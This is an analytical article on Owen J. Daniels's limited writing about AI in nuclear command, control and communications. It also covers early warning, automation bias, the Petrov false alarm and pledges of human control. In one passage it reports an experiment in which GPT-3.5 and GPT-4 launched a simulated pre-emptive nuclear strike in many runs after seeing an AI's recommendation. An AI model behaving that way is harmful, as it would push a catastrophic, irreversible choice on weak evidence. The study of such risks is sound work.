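# Owen J. Daniels on artificial intelligence in nuclear command, control and communications

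## What has Owen J. Daniels written about AI in nuclear command and control?

Owen J. Daniels studies military artificial intelligence (AI) at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He has written a good deal about how armed forces adopt AI and how governments can show what they intend to do with it, but very little about nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 comprises the people, procedures and equipment that detect an attack, inform the leaders who may order nuclear use, and carry their orders to the forces. No title on CSET's list of his work concerns NC3, and his essays that mention nuclear weapons give them only a sentence or two. Readers therefore have to infer his view of AI in NC3 from his arguments about other subjects, and they can easily credit him with more than he wrote.

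### How a warning becomes an order

The American system is the best documented, though many details remain secret. If a missile leaves a silo several thousand miles away, satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of its exhaust within a minute or so, and ground radars pick it up some minutes later, when it climbs above their horizon. The radar detection matters because infrared and radar work on different physical principles, so a single fault is unlikely to produce a false reading in both. Officers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command, which the United States and Canada run together, compare the reports and judge how confident they are that the attack is real. If they think it may be, the military sets up a conference with the president and presents options that planners prepared long beforehand.

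Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine can take much less, so the president may have only minutes to decide. The president uses a code to prove their identity. A command centre then sends a short encrypted message by several routes, and crews in missile bunkers, submarines and bombers check it against their own codes before they act.

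Strictly speaking, nuclear command and control is the exercise of authority over nuclear weapons. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) also includes the systems that make this possible, and most proposals for AI concern those systems.

With a human in the loop, a system cannot complete a given action until a person approves it. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the US Department of Defense promised a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions ..." to begin or end nuclear use. The full sentence appears in *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided* (2023), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The word "informing" extends the promise beyond the launch order to the warning that comes before it. The sentence does not specify which actions count as critical, and other nuclear powers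 have not done so either. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Daryl Kimball calls the principle necessary but insufficient, because states have no agreed definition of it and no accountability mechanism.

What the phrase is worth depends on where in the chain it applies.

**Early warning.** In *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, Agahi (2026) describes today's American early-warning systems as semi-automated, meaning that they detect and track possible launches with some human involvement. She sees room for AI to improve how the systems process, verify and present information as the United States modernises its NC3. Conventional automation follows rules that engineers wrote, whereas a machine-learning system infers its own from examples, and people may find it hard to work out why it flagged one heat source and ignored another. Because no officer approves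 every satellite reading, a human in the loop at this step can only review what the software has let through.

**Assessment and advice.** A decision-support system is software that gathers, sorts or interprets information, or proposes options, for a person who decides. AI could merge satellite and radar reports into one picture, estimate the chance of a false alarm, or compare possible responses. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”*, having a human “in the loop” has historically meant that a human decision-maker verifies and analyses the information that the NC3 system supplies. This is a real safeguard if the person has something to check the information against, but a weaker one if the same software has already combined the satellite and radar data, because the officer then sees one conclusion instead of two independent reports. The phrase also does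 not specify how much time the person has to check. A separate problem is that people under pressure might not check at all because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output more than its reliability warrants.

The promise that a person will choose is firmest at the leader's decision. It does not cover how the options reached the leader, who ranked them, or which ones a planning tool left out.

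**Communications.** Software could route an order around jammed or destroyed links and monitor the networks for intruders, as commercial telecommunications software already does. Having a human in the loop means that such software cannot originate an order and cannot release one without approval. Human approval does not ensure that the right message gets through, which depends on engineering.

Maintenance and planning are the least alarming uses. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Herbert Lin lists planning and predictive maintenance (forecasting which part will fail, and when) among the areas where AI could make nuclear operations more efficient, as long as people still exercise judgment in critical decisions. Planning is the riskier of the two, because the software helps write the options that a president may one day read in a hurry. A wrong forecast about a cooling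 pump wastes money or reduces readiness, and technicians can inspect the pump.

Launch authority differs from all of these because the machine would make the decision. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, sees a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgment in authorising or carrying out a launch. Shanahan is a retired US Air Force lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders would never have handed over that decision because they trust their own judgment too much, the public would be outraged, and the existing machinery is old and enormously expensive to change. This seems right about the formal power to launch, but it is less reassuring about advice from AI. The article also holds that leaders would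 not blindly follow a machine against their own judgment, but during an attack that judgment rests largely on what the warning system reports.

The Soviet Union set an awkward precedent when it built Perimetr, which Western writers call the Dead Hand, to retaliate even if an attack had killed the leadership. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, describes it as an automated launch system and mentions media reports that it now uses AI, without confirming them. The article also explains that a state might want such a system because an enemy who knows that retaliation is automatic has less reason to test that state's resolve. By most accounts, a small crew in a bunker still had to act before Perimetr's missiles could launch. If so, the system had humans in the loop, but they would have acted on a machine's finding that the country's leaders were dead.

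### What Daniels has published

Daniels is not one of the main contributors to the literature on AI in nuclear command and control, and has published nothing comparable to the following two works. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) revisit their 2024 article, in which they found both opportunities and risks in bringing AI into the nuclear chain of command. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner 2025) is a technical primer written for the Institute for Security and Technology.

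Daniels's background is in military AI generally. He is Associate Director of Analysis at CSET, where he leads work on AI governance. Before that he worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research organisation that serves the Pentagon. His work there covered the ethics of AI and autonomy, norms for autonomous weapons, and concepts for how the American military services would fight together. He has also been an associate director at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank where he is now a nonresident senior fellow in the Forward Defense programme.

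In *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI*, an early article from that research, Daniels and Williams (2020) argued that developers should take up legal and ethical questions at the start of a design. Their example was a Pentagon research programme for a system that moves ahead of a foot patrol and looks for threats. They reasoned that a system that cannot determine whether someone is a combatant must be able to refer the question to its operator, so designers have to leave the operator enough time to review the system's conclusions. The article does not mention nuclear weapons, though a president with minutes to decide faces a much worse version of the same problem.

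In his next relevant article, *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, Daniels (2021) criticised the habit of judging military AI by speed alone. (The OODA loop models decision-making in combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting.) He mentioned nuclear deterrence in one sentence, which added uncertainty about AI's possible effects on it to a list of the dangers of fast machines and cited a 2019 article by two other writers in a footnote. Another passage may be more useful for thinking about NC3. In it, Daniels judged that AI's best near-term prospects lay in support work such as maintenance, where representative data exist. Lin reached a similar preference for the nuclear case by weighing benefits against drawbacks. Daniels's reason also applies with some force to early warning, since there are no data from a real nuclear missile attack, but this is an inference from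 his argument that he did not draw himself.

The Lawfare essay of 21 December 2022, *The AI “Revolution in Military Affairs”* (Daniels 2022), has slightly more. Daniels names nuclear weapons and German blitzkrieg as past examples of such revolutions. In the conclusion, he allows that AI's impact could one day be transformative "in areas like cyberwarfare or even nuclear deterrence", but he does not explain how. Deterrence is a wider subject than NC3. AI that helped one country find another's missile submarines could upset deterrence without affecting anyone's warning system or chain of command, so the remark is not evidence that he holds a view about AI in either.

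In October 2023 CSET published *Decoding Intentions*, which Daniels wrote with Andrew Imbrie and Helen Toner. It concerns costly signals, meaning statements or actions that hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it fails to keep its word. Its three case studies cover military AI and autonomy, AI and democratic values, and companies' release of large language models. The executive summary refers to nuclear history once, where the three cite the hotline that Washington set up with Moscow after the Cuban Missile Crisis as an example of useful communication between rivals. They then warn that today's information environment has many more actors in it.

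Daniels then wrote two shorter articles alone. The first appeared in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 15 December 2023. CSET's notice of it, *Costly signaling* (2023), describes it as discussing the Biden administration's executive order on AI and the need for clear signals in policy. The second appeared in LUFTLED, the Norwegian air power journal, in April 2024, and its title suggests that it returned to the OODA loop. CSET's one-sentence notice, *Stuck between Real and Ideal* (2024), calls it an analysis of AI's military impact. Neither notice mentions nuclear weapons.

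### The thesis of *AI and the Future of War*

Daniels's largest claim about military AI is that it has not yet revolutionised war. He takes the idea of a revolution in military affairs from Andrew Marshall, who directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for decades and adapted the idea from Soviet theorists. In the Lawfare essay, Daniels defines such a revolution as a new combination of operational innovation and organisational change, often driven by technology, that makes earlier ways of fighting obsolete. New equipment alone does not qualify. He notes that the American and Japanese navies both had advanced aircraft carriers for their time, but the Americans worked out the operations and structures that displaced the battleship.

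Daniels breaks the idea of a military revolution into four parts and checks AI against each: technological change, military systems, kinds of operation and forms of organisation. In 2022 the technology was changing rapidly but unevenly, and systems often failed outside the conditions of their training or when deliberately manipulated. Military systems were evolving, more broadly than deeply. He found almost no new kinds of operation or forms of organisation in the United States or China, and neither country had restructured its forces around AI. *The “AI RMA”*, his longer prize-winning paper, concludes that in the near term AI is more likely to complete the "reconnaissance-strike" revolution than to start a new one, a view that still guides his work. Soviet theorists saw that revolution, the pairing of long-range sensors with precision weapons, coming by the 1980s.

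The essay appeared three weeks after the release of ChatGPT, and its technical assessment is now dated. By March 2026 the US military had confirmed that it was using advanced AI tools in the conflict with Iran. Daniels has nonetheless kept the essay's conclusion. According to the publisher's description of *AI and the Future of War* (Daniels, 2026), he argues that AI is helping militaries to realise long-foreseen uses, including some that Cold War technologists wrongly expected to transform war in their own day. He argues that the difficulty of combining people with machines, and of operating on changeable battlefields, still impedes more fundamental change. He also says leaders have less and less time to develop safe, governable systems and reach an international understanding on responsible use.

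Under this definition, faster targeting that kills more people counts as evolution as long as armies keep their doctrine and structure. This is a defensible way to describe the character of warfare and a useful corrective to sensational headlines, but it gives little guidance on NC3. New warning software could change what a president believes during a crisis without altering any unit or manual, and this would count as almost no change under Daniels's four tests.

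Daniels's book might close some of this gap. Polity Press set the paperback's publication for 27 November 2026, and two booksellers' listings, one of them German, still had it on pre-order. The publisher's description does not mention nuclear weapons. The subject tags on the non-German listing include tank warfare, special operations, encryption and "cyber arms control", but nothing nuclear.

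## Why might a human final decision not be enough?

A leader can keep sole authority over nuclear weapons and still order their use because of a false warning, or because a conventional war has moved too fast for anyone to follow. Daniels's 2021 essay on the OODA loop criticizes speed mainly in conventional warfare, but the criticism helps explain both dangers. His 2024 LUFTLED article may revise parts of the argument.

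### Daniels on speed and misplaced trust

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, devised the OODA loop for fighter pilots. Between two pilots in similar aircraft, the one who completes the cycle faster should win. Military planners have since stretched the idea to cover whole campaigns, and AI enthusiasts say AI will let commanders decide faster than an enemy can respond.

Daniels thinks this use of the model misleads planners. Those who talk about outpacing an adversary's loop may wrongly assume that the adversary has similar information and reasons the same way. They may also neglect the quality and timing of decisions. A side that rushes through its own loop can lose track of its opponent's and miss the best moment to act. It is also unclear whether the model applies to anything larger than a dogfight. A war involves many people who work at different speeds and depend on one another, so more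 can go wrong, and pressure to act quickly makes a faulty observation more damaging.

Some of Daniels's complaints about the technology are out of date, because image recognition is much better than it was in 2021. But he also argues that near-machine speed might be undesirable even if AI worked perfectly. People might have to change how they work to avoid automation bias. An enemy could still hide information, and leaders who did not understand the limits of their tools might then choose badly. He proposes teaching operators and commanders at every level what the software can and cannot do.

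Most of this applies to NC3, although Daniels makes the connection only in one sentence on deterrence. A false reading from a warning satellite is a faulty observation, and a president with minutes to respond has little chance to correct it. Timing also matters more than in air combat, because retaliating early on a doubtful warning can start a war by mistake, and a country whose forces can survive an attack gains little by acting early.

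His objection to speed needs qualifying in the nuclear case. A commander in a conventional war can often choose a slower pace, but a missile's flight time limits how long a president has to decide. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) that using software to detect a launch sooner could allow slower, more deliberate reasoning afterwards. The benefit depends on whether the warning is reliable.

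### A false warning that a person believes

On 26 September 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, judged it a false alarm. He later said that the system showed only five missiles, that he expected a real first strike to involve far more, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had caused the false alarm. Horowitz writes that Petrov reported a malfunction to his superiors, whereas Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, write that he decided not to pass the warning up the chain of command.

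On either account, the person who prevented disaster was a duty officer, several steps below anyone who could order a launch. If Petrov had passed the warning on as genuine and the Soviet leadership had retaliated, a human would still have made the final decision.

Oko did not use machine learning. Horowitz thinks AI could make a repeat more dangerous. A government that trusted its software completely might remove the watch officers, or a future officer in Petrov's position might defer to the machine.

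Deferring to an alarm would usually be a mistake, because real attacks are so rare. Suppose, in an example that is not Daniels's, that 1 ambiguous event in 1,000,000 is a real attack, and that a detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of other events. Over a million events, it would raise an average of 0.99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is therefore 0.99 divided by about 1,001, or roughly 1 in 1,000.

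A second sensor changes this greatly if it fails for different reasons than the first. The table assumes that all sensors have the same error rates and that officers treat a warning as serious only when every sensor agrees.

| Sensors | Expected real attacks flagged, per million events | False alarms, per million events | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.99 | about 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
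| Two, fully independent | 0.98 | about 1 | about 1 in 2 |
| Two, where a tenth of one sensor's false alarms also fool the other | 0.98 | about 100 | about 1 in 100 |
| Three, fully independent | 0.97 | about 0.001 | about 999 in 1,000 |

Requiring two sensors to agree raises the share of missed attacks from 1% to about 2%. The gain in reliability is far larger, but it shrinks quickly if the sensors share a weakness. Software that merges satellite and radar data could introduce one if a flaw in the model distorts how it reads both. The error rates would also be uncertain because, as Horowitz points out, developers would have to train a warning algorithm on simulated attacks.

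The result also depends on how likely an attack seemed before the alarm. If 1 event in 1,000 were an attack, as a leader might believe at the height of a crisis, a single alarm from the same detector would be right about half the time. So whatever shapes that belief can matter as much as the sensor. The Soviet Union had a computer program, VRYAN, that estimated the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears. Its bias contributed to a scare later in 1983, when the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on higher readiness during Able Archer, a NATO exercise.

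### Do people trust the machine too much?

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's bad advice, or to do nothing because the machine gave no alert. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita 2024), three of Daniels's colleagues at CSET examine incidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defences. They find that automation bias can cause knowledgeable people to make even obvious errors.

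Air defence is the closest of these to nuclear warning, and people have trusted its automated systems both too much and too little. Horowitz attributes friendly-fire deaths in 2003 partly to false confidence in how the Patriot missile system told friend from foe. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) says the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress.

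Kahn and colleagues also tested whether future officers are especially prone to automation bias. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft they saw in a picture belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, which the researchers attributed either to an AI or to a human analyst, and could change their answer. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or under, from nine countries, who had attended university and done the same task in 2022.

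The main analysis covers the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. In trials where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. The cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the AI had been tested, changing their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described it as extensively tested.

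The researchers suggest that military education helps but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, and the two surveys were three years apart. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The analysis adjusts for practice scores but cannot rule out other differences between the groups.

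Both groups in the experiment also failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, so an NC3 officer might likewise ignore software that correctly identified a warning as false. The researchers left out the harder rounds, in which part of the aircraft was hidden and nobody could verify the advice by eye. An officer looking at a single fused assessment of a missile attack may be similarly unable to verify it.

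Direct evidence from nuclear settings is scarce. *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026), a workshop report for the European Leadership Network, describes the effect of new technologies on nuclear decisions as a neglected area of risk. An undergraduate thesis experiment put 113 people in a situation like Petrov's. In each of five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, they decided whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike, with 25 warning indicators and under two minutes to choose. Some also saw what they believed was an AI's assessment. In the last crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the supposed AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended striking first.

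Among people whose AI had been reliable until then, 31.4% launched, compared with 8.8% of those with no AI and 9.1% of those who had seen the AI make one glaring mistake earlier. That was roughly a dozen launches in the first group and three or four in each of the others, and most participants had no relevant expertise. The experiment suggests that a short record of success can lead people to discount evidence in front of them, and that seeing one failure can restore their caution. It does not show that people trusted the AI because it was a machine, since no group received the same advice from a human.

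The same experiment included two language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with ten runs in each condition. Neither model launched in any run without the AI's advice. With it, GPT-3.5 launched in 90% of runs and GPT-4 in 40%. Both models are now long out of date, so these results are a poor guide to the models of 2026.

Horowitz expects experience to reduce the problem. In his model, people first trust a new technology too much, then trust it too little as it improves, and eventually learn what it can do. He acknowledges that training can shorten the process and that a little excess suspicion may be useful in missile warning. The cadet results fit this model, though Horowitz also co-wrote that study.

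However, the right experience is hard to gain in nuclear warning. Officers can practise with simulations and learn from false alarms, but they will probably never see the software identify a real nuclear attack. A long run of good performance by the software may even lead them to rely on it too much. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Training that includes convincing software failures seems more promising than time on the job.

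### AI that leaders do not know about

Shanahan is concerned about software outside the nuclear system as well as inside it. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and many conventional sensors, intelligence tools and networks feed into them or could. An analyst might use computer vision to look for missile launchers, or a language model to help frame a problem, and the result could reach a nuclear briefing without any mention that AI was used. Errors could pass from one system to the next, and an adversary could add fabricated audio or video, leaving leaders with false confidence in what they knew.

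Such tools would influence how likely an attack seemed before any alarm sounded. They could also make reports look independent when all of them came from one model's mistake.

In June 2026 Scharre and Depp wrote that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continued in areas such as the cybersecurity of NC3. The department was concentrating on using AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. That is reassuring about the formal nuclear system, but it makes the concern about relying on a human final decision more pressing, because Shanahan expects AI to influence nuclear decisions unnoticed through intelligence analysis and planning.

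Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would at least prompt questions, but a president who learned that AI had contributed to a briefing would still not know how much to discount it. A separate assessment by people who had not used the same tools would help more, but they would have to prepare it before the crisis became urgent.

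### When conventional war speeds up

AI could also contribute to nuclear war without producing a false warning. Daniels raises the risk of inadvertent escalation, in which one side acts deliberately but doesn't realise that it is crossing a line that matters to the other. He cites a 2020 wargame by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in which decisions at machine speed led to quicker escalation and weakened deterrence. The machines were also worse than humans might have been at responding to signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate. A wargame cannot establish how likely such outcomes are.

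Targeting has become much faster since Daniels wrote. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with 20 people instead of more than 2,000. In the 2026 war with Iran, the system reportedly gave commanders in minutes information that had once taken hours or days. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so that war offers little evidence of how a nuclear-armed state would react to targeting at that speed.

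Suppose targeting software proposes striking an enemy radar that guides air defences. An officer checks the target and approves the strike. The radar also detects nuclear missiles, so the enemy takes its loss as a sign that a nuclear attack is coming and prepares to fire first. People made all of these decisions, and none of them wanted a nuclear war. A slower campaign would have given the attackers more time to find out what else the radar did, and the defenders more time to ask about the strike.

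Horowitz describes a related danger. Before anyone fires, leaders who fear a very rapid conventional defeat may adopt riskier nuclear policies, such as planning to launch as soon as they receive warning of an attack or authorising subordinates in advance to launch. He also gives a reason not to worry too much, which is that nuclear war plans already assume a conventional war is going badly and time is short.

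Horowitz thinks the deciding factor is a country's confidence in its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Leaders who are sure their submarines will survive can wait to see whether a warning is real, but those who expect to lose their weapons are under pressure to use them and may find automation more tempting. He suggests North Korea and perhaps Pakistan as examples of the latter.

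This is persuasive, and it implies that a survivable arsenal may protect against false alarms better than any rule about software. But Shanahan fears that AI could help an adversary track submarines and mobile missile launchers, which could weaken confidence that the arsenal would survive. Horowitz is more doubtful, because tracking submarines would take enormous numbers of sensors and better batteries, and mobile launchers can move before a strike arrives. Secure forces also only help if leaders are willing to wait. For decades the United States has had submarines that are very hard to find, yet it keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles on warning.

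### Would leaders hand over the launch itself?

There is a strategic argument for automating a launch, even if leaders are as reluctant to do it as the AI Frontiers article expects. In a game of chicken, a driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window shows that they cannot swerve. Automating retaliation might likewise make a leader's threat more believable, since a computer would not hesitate.

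Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with three surveys in Britain. Participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO responds with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, and in the other an AI system will launch automatically.

In a 2023 survey of 800 members of the public, the automated threat raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by about 12 percentage points more than the human-controlled one. 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, compared with 10.9% for the human-controlled one. A second survey of about 1,060 people used milder wording that left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. The automated threat still seemed more credible, but its effect on willingness to defy Putin was no longer statistically significant.

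In the third survey, 117 members of Parliament thought nuclear use about equally likely with automation (39.1%) and without it (38.5%). Yet their support for defying the threat was about 9 percentage points lower when a machine controlled the launch. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to explain to voters.

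These results give leaders only a weak incentive to automate. Automation did not make the threat more credible to the members of Parliament, who are closer to real decision-makers than the public is. The scenario also removed a major practical obstacle by telling participants that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A real government would have to convince its enemies of that, and they would have good reason to suspect a bluff.

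## Can governments' promises of human control over nuclear weapons be believed?

The United States, Britain, France and China have said that people will control the use of nuclear weapons. A government that secretly planned to automate its forces would have good reason to say the same, so a rival can learn little from the promise alone. *Decoding Intentions*, which Daniels wrote with Imbrie and Toner, offers a way to judge such promises, although its three case studies concern other kinds of AI policy.

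### What makes a promise costly

Political scientists call a message cheap talk when a government loses nothing by sending it or going back on it. Allies can often rely on cheap talk because they want the same outcome, but rivals can't because each gains if the other wrongly thinks it harmless. A costly signal, which does involve a loss, is more informative if an honest government would accept that loss and a dishonest one wouldn't.

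Daniels, Imbrie and Toner describe four kinds of cost, which differ in when the government incurs them and whether it can avoid them. The examples in the third column come from CSET's executive summary. The NC3 examples are illustrations and do not come from Daniels, Imbrie and Toner.

| Mechanism | When the government pays | The authors' example | An NC3 illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models | A president promises allies that software will never order a launch |
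| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens next | A large investment in testing facilities | A government builds a centre to test warning software |
| Installment costs | Repeatedly in the future | Sustained verification of AI systems | A government pays every year for a second team that assesses warnings without AI |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but later conduct can offset them | Investment in more interpretable AI models | A government buys dearer software that officers can question, and recovers the cost through easier checking if it keeps those officers |

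A public pledge ties a government's hands more tightly the more likely a breach is to be exposed. Suppose, in an example added here, that a government would gain 10 units by promising human control and secretly breaking the promise, but would lose 50 if it were found out. With a 10% chance of exposure, the expected loss is 5, so a dishonest government would still make the promise. The false promise would stop being worthwhile once the chance of exposure rose above 20% (10 divided by 50).

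Rivals can believe a promise that a government has almost no temptation to break, but they also learn almost nothing from it. The promise not to let a machine order a launch may be one of these. Rivals would learn more from a promise to limit AI in warning and planning, because armed forces want those tools, but outsiders would find a breach much harder to detect.

Daniels and his co-authors admit that signals can be noisy and confuse some audiences. Governments also send unintended signals, and several messages sent at once may contradict one another. For example, Kimball notes in his Arms Control Association article that the Pentagon promotes AI as a source of "decision advantage" in a crisis. A Chinese officer who hears that phrase alongside a promise of human control may not know which to believe.

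CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* also warns of tensions between transparency, privacy and security. These would be severe in NC3, because a government might have to reveal how a step works to prove that an officer must approve it. An enemy could then use that knowledge to disrupt the step.

Neither of CSET's summaries connects the military case study with the pledges on nuclear use or the talks between Washington and Beijing. CSET's notice of Daniels's Bulletin article does not mention the pledges or the talks either, although the article appeared a month after Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI. Judging the nuclear pledges by this theory therefore extends Daniels's work, and he may not agree with the results.

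### From the 2022 pledges to Lima

In a joint paper for the August 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), Britain, France and the United States promised to keep "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. The United States used nearly the same wording that October in its Nuclear Posture Review, where it promised to keep a human in the loop for the president's decisions.

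Both documents state policy and have no legal force. A later government can abandon either without asking its legislature, and neither provides for inspections. The joint paper probably constrains governments a little more, since one that withdrew would have to explain itself to two allies and to the other members of the treaty.

The Biden administration reaffirmed the American promise in an AI framework in October 2024, according to Michael Klare and Xiaodon Liang of the Arms Control Association. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* says that a national security memorandum the same month barred the use of AI to bypass existing launch procedures. Repeating the promise makes it more embarrassing to reverse, but does not help anyone outside the government check whether it is being kept.

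In February 2023 the State Department published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of voluntary guidelines that it wanted other countries to support. Its first version included a clause on nuclear weapons that closely followed the three-power paper. The revised text of November 2023, which other governments endorsed, has no such clause. A year later, Klare and Liang described the declaration as recommending humans in the loop for nuclear decisions, which fits only the February version.

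The Washington Times (2023) reported that by mid-November 45 countries, not including China, were working with the United States on the declaration. Nearly all the countries Washington was recruiting had no nuclear weapons, which may explain why it removed the clause. American policy did not change, but a rival who compared the two texts could have taken the deletion for a retreat, the kind of unintended signal that Daniels and his co-authors warn about.

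Biden and Xi met in California the same month and agreed to start talks on AI risk and safety. Chinese officials had shown signs that they might renounce AI control of nuclear weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), but the American account of the meeting did not expressly link the talks to nuclear weapons. Delegations from the two countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 but issued no joint statement and announced no commitments, so there was nothing to verify. CEPA's *China, the US, and Averting Nuclear Gotterdammerung* quotes a complaint that two major nuclear and AI powers could not reach "a meeting of the minds on basically anything in those spaces".

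Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) describe this statement as an echo of the three-power paper of 2022. Each government reported the point in its own account of the meeting, but they signed no agreement and set up no way to check compliance.

The Lima sentence is also narrower than the earlier text from Britain, France and the United States, because it covers only the decision and not the actions that inform or execute it. China could let software discard satellite readings, rank the remaining threats and recommend a response without breaking its promise, as long as a person then made the decision. The Lima wording would allow the United States to do the same, although its own 2022 policy would still apply.

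The Lima agreement was still an achievement, because China had resisted any public declaration until then. GZERO Media reports that China had also refused for months to discuss nuclear arms at all. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview whose guests include a former State Department specialist in nuclear arms control, treats the agreement as only a starting point.

### A statute and a vote

Senator Edward Markey argued in 2023 that a leader's word was not enough and wanted a law that would bind later leaders to the policy. Congress partly met this demand in December 2024 with section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which makes it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards. Those safeguards include the checks that show an order is genuine and the principle that people must take positive action to execute a president's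 decision.

This law has more standing than a posture review because only Congress can repeal it. However, it states a policy and creates no offence, penalty or inspection regime. It also protects human control over the execution of an order more clearly than human control over the information behind it. Congress can check compliance to some extent, because it can question officials in secret and withhold money, but China and Russia can see only what Congress publishes.

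Guerra (2025), in *Modernizing Arms Control*, argues for a stronger law that would make human oversight part of US policy on NC3, and considers such a law essential but insufficient. A ban on automating a launch would have some value as a signal, because a president who wanted to do so would first have to persuade Congress, probably in public. But the ban could not reassure China about classified software unless China trusted Congress to find and expose a breach.

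In late 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the possible risks of AI in nuclear command, control and communications. It called on nuclear-armed states to keep these systems under human control and oversight. More than 100 states supported it, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The resolution does not bind states or provide for inspectors.

Daniels and his co-authors list votes in multilateral bodies as one way of tying hands, so Washington and Moscow passed up an easy opportunity when they voted against the General Assembly resolution. Their votes do not prove that either wants to automate a launch. A government can support human control and still object to a resolution's wording or to the idea that the General Assembly should supervise its arsenal. But a state that already has a policy of human control weakens that signal when it votes against a resolution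 with much the same aim.

### Washington, Beijing and Moscow in late 2026

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The Business Times reported in *‘Under human control’* (2026) that Xi urged that AI remain under human control, while Trump resisted new curbs. A channel can help in a crisis if officials staff it and trust what they hear, but setting one up does not commit either side to limit anything in NC3.

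The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a television interview the next day, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an agreement on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it: humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes; AI may not be autonomous "for major military actions"; and no major military operation may begin without human involvement.

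These commitments differ. "Any military decisions" could include a warning system's decision to discard a satellite reading, which a rule about launching major operations would not cover. Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the quoted remarks, though a nuclear strike would be a major operation. Being involved is also weaker than being in control, because an officer who only presses a button on a machine's advice is still involved. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

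Russia has made no public promise equivalent to the Lima statement, but Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in declaring that nuclear war must never be fought. The three also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force countries to comply. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismisses the nuclear passage as a vow that Reagan and Gorbachev made 41 years earlier. His list of what the three leaders agreed does not include AI.

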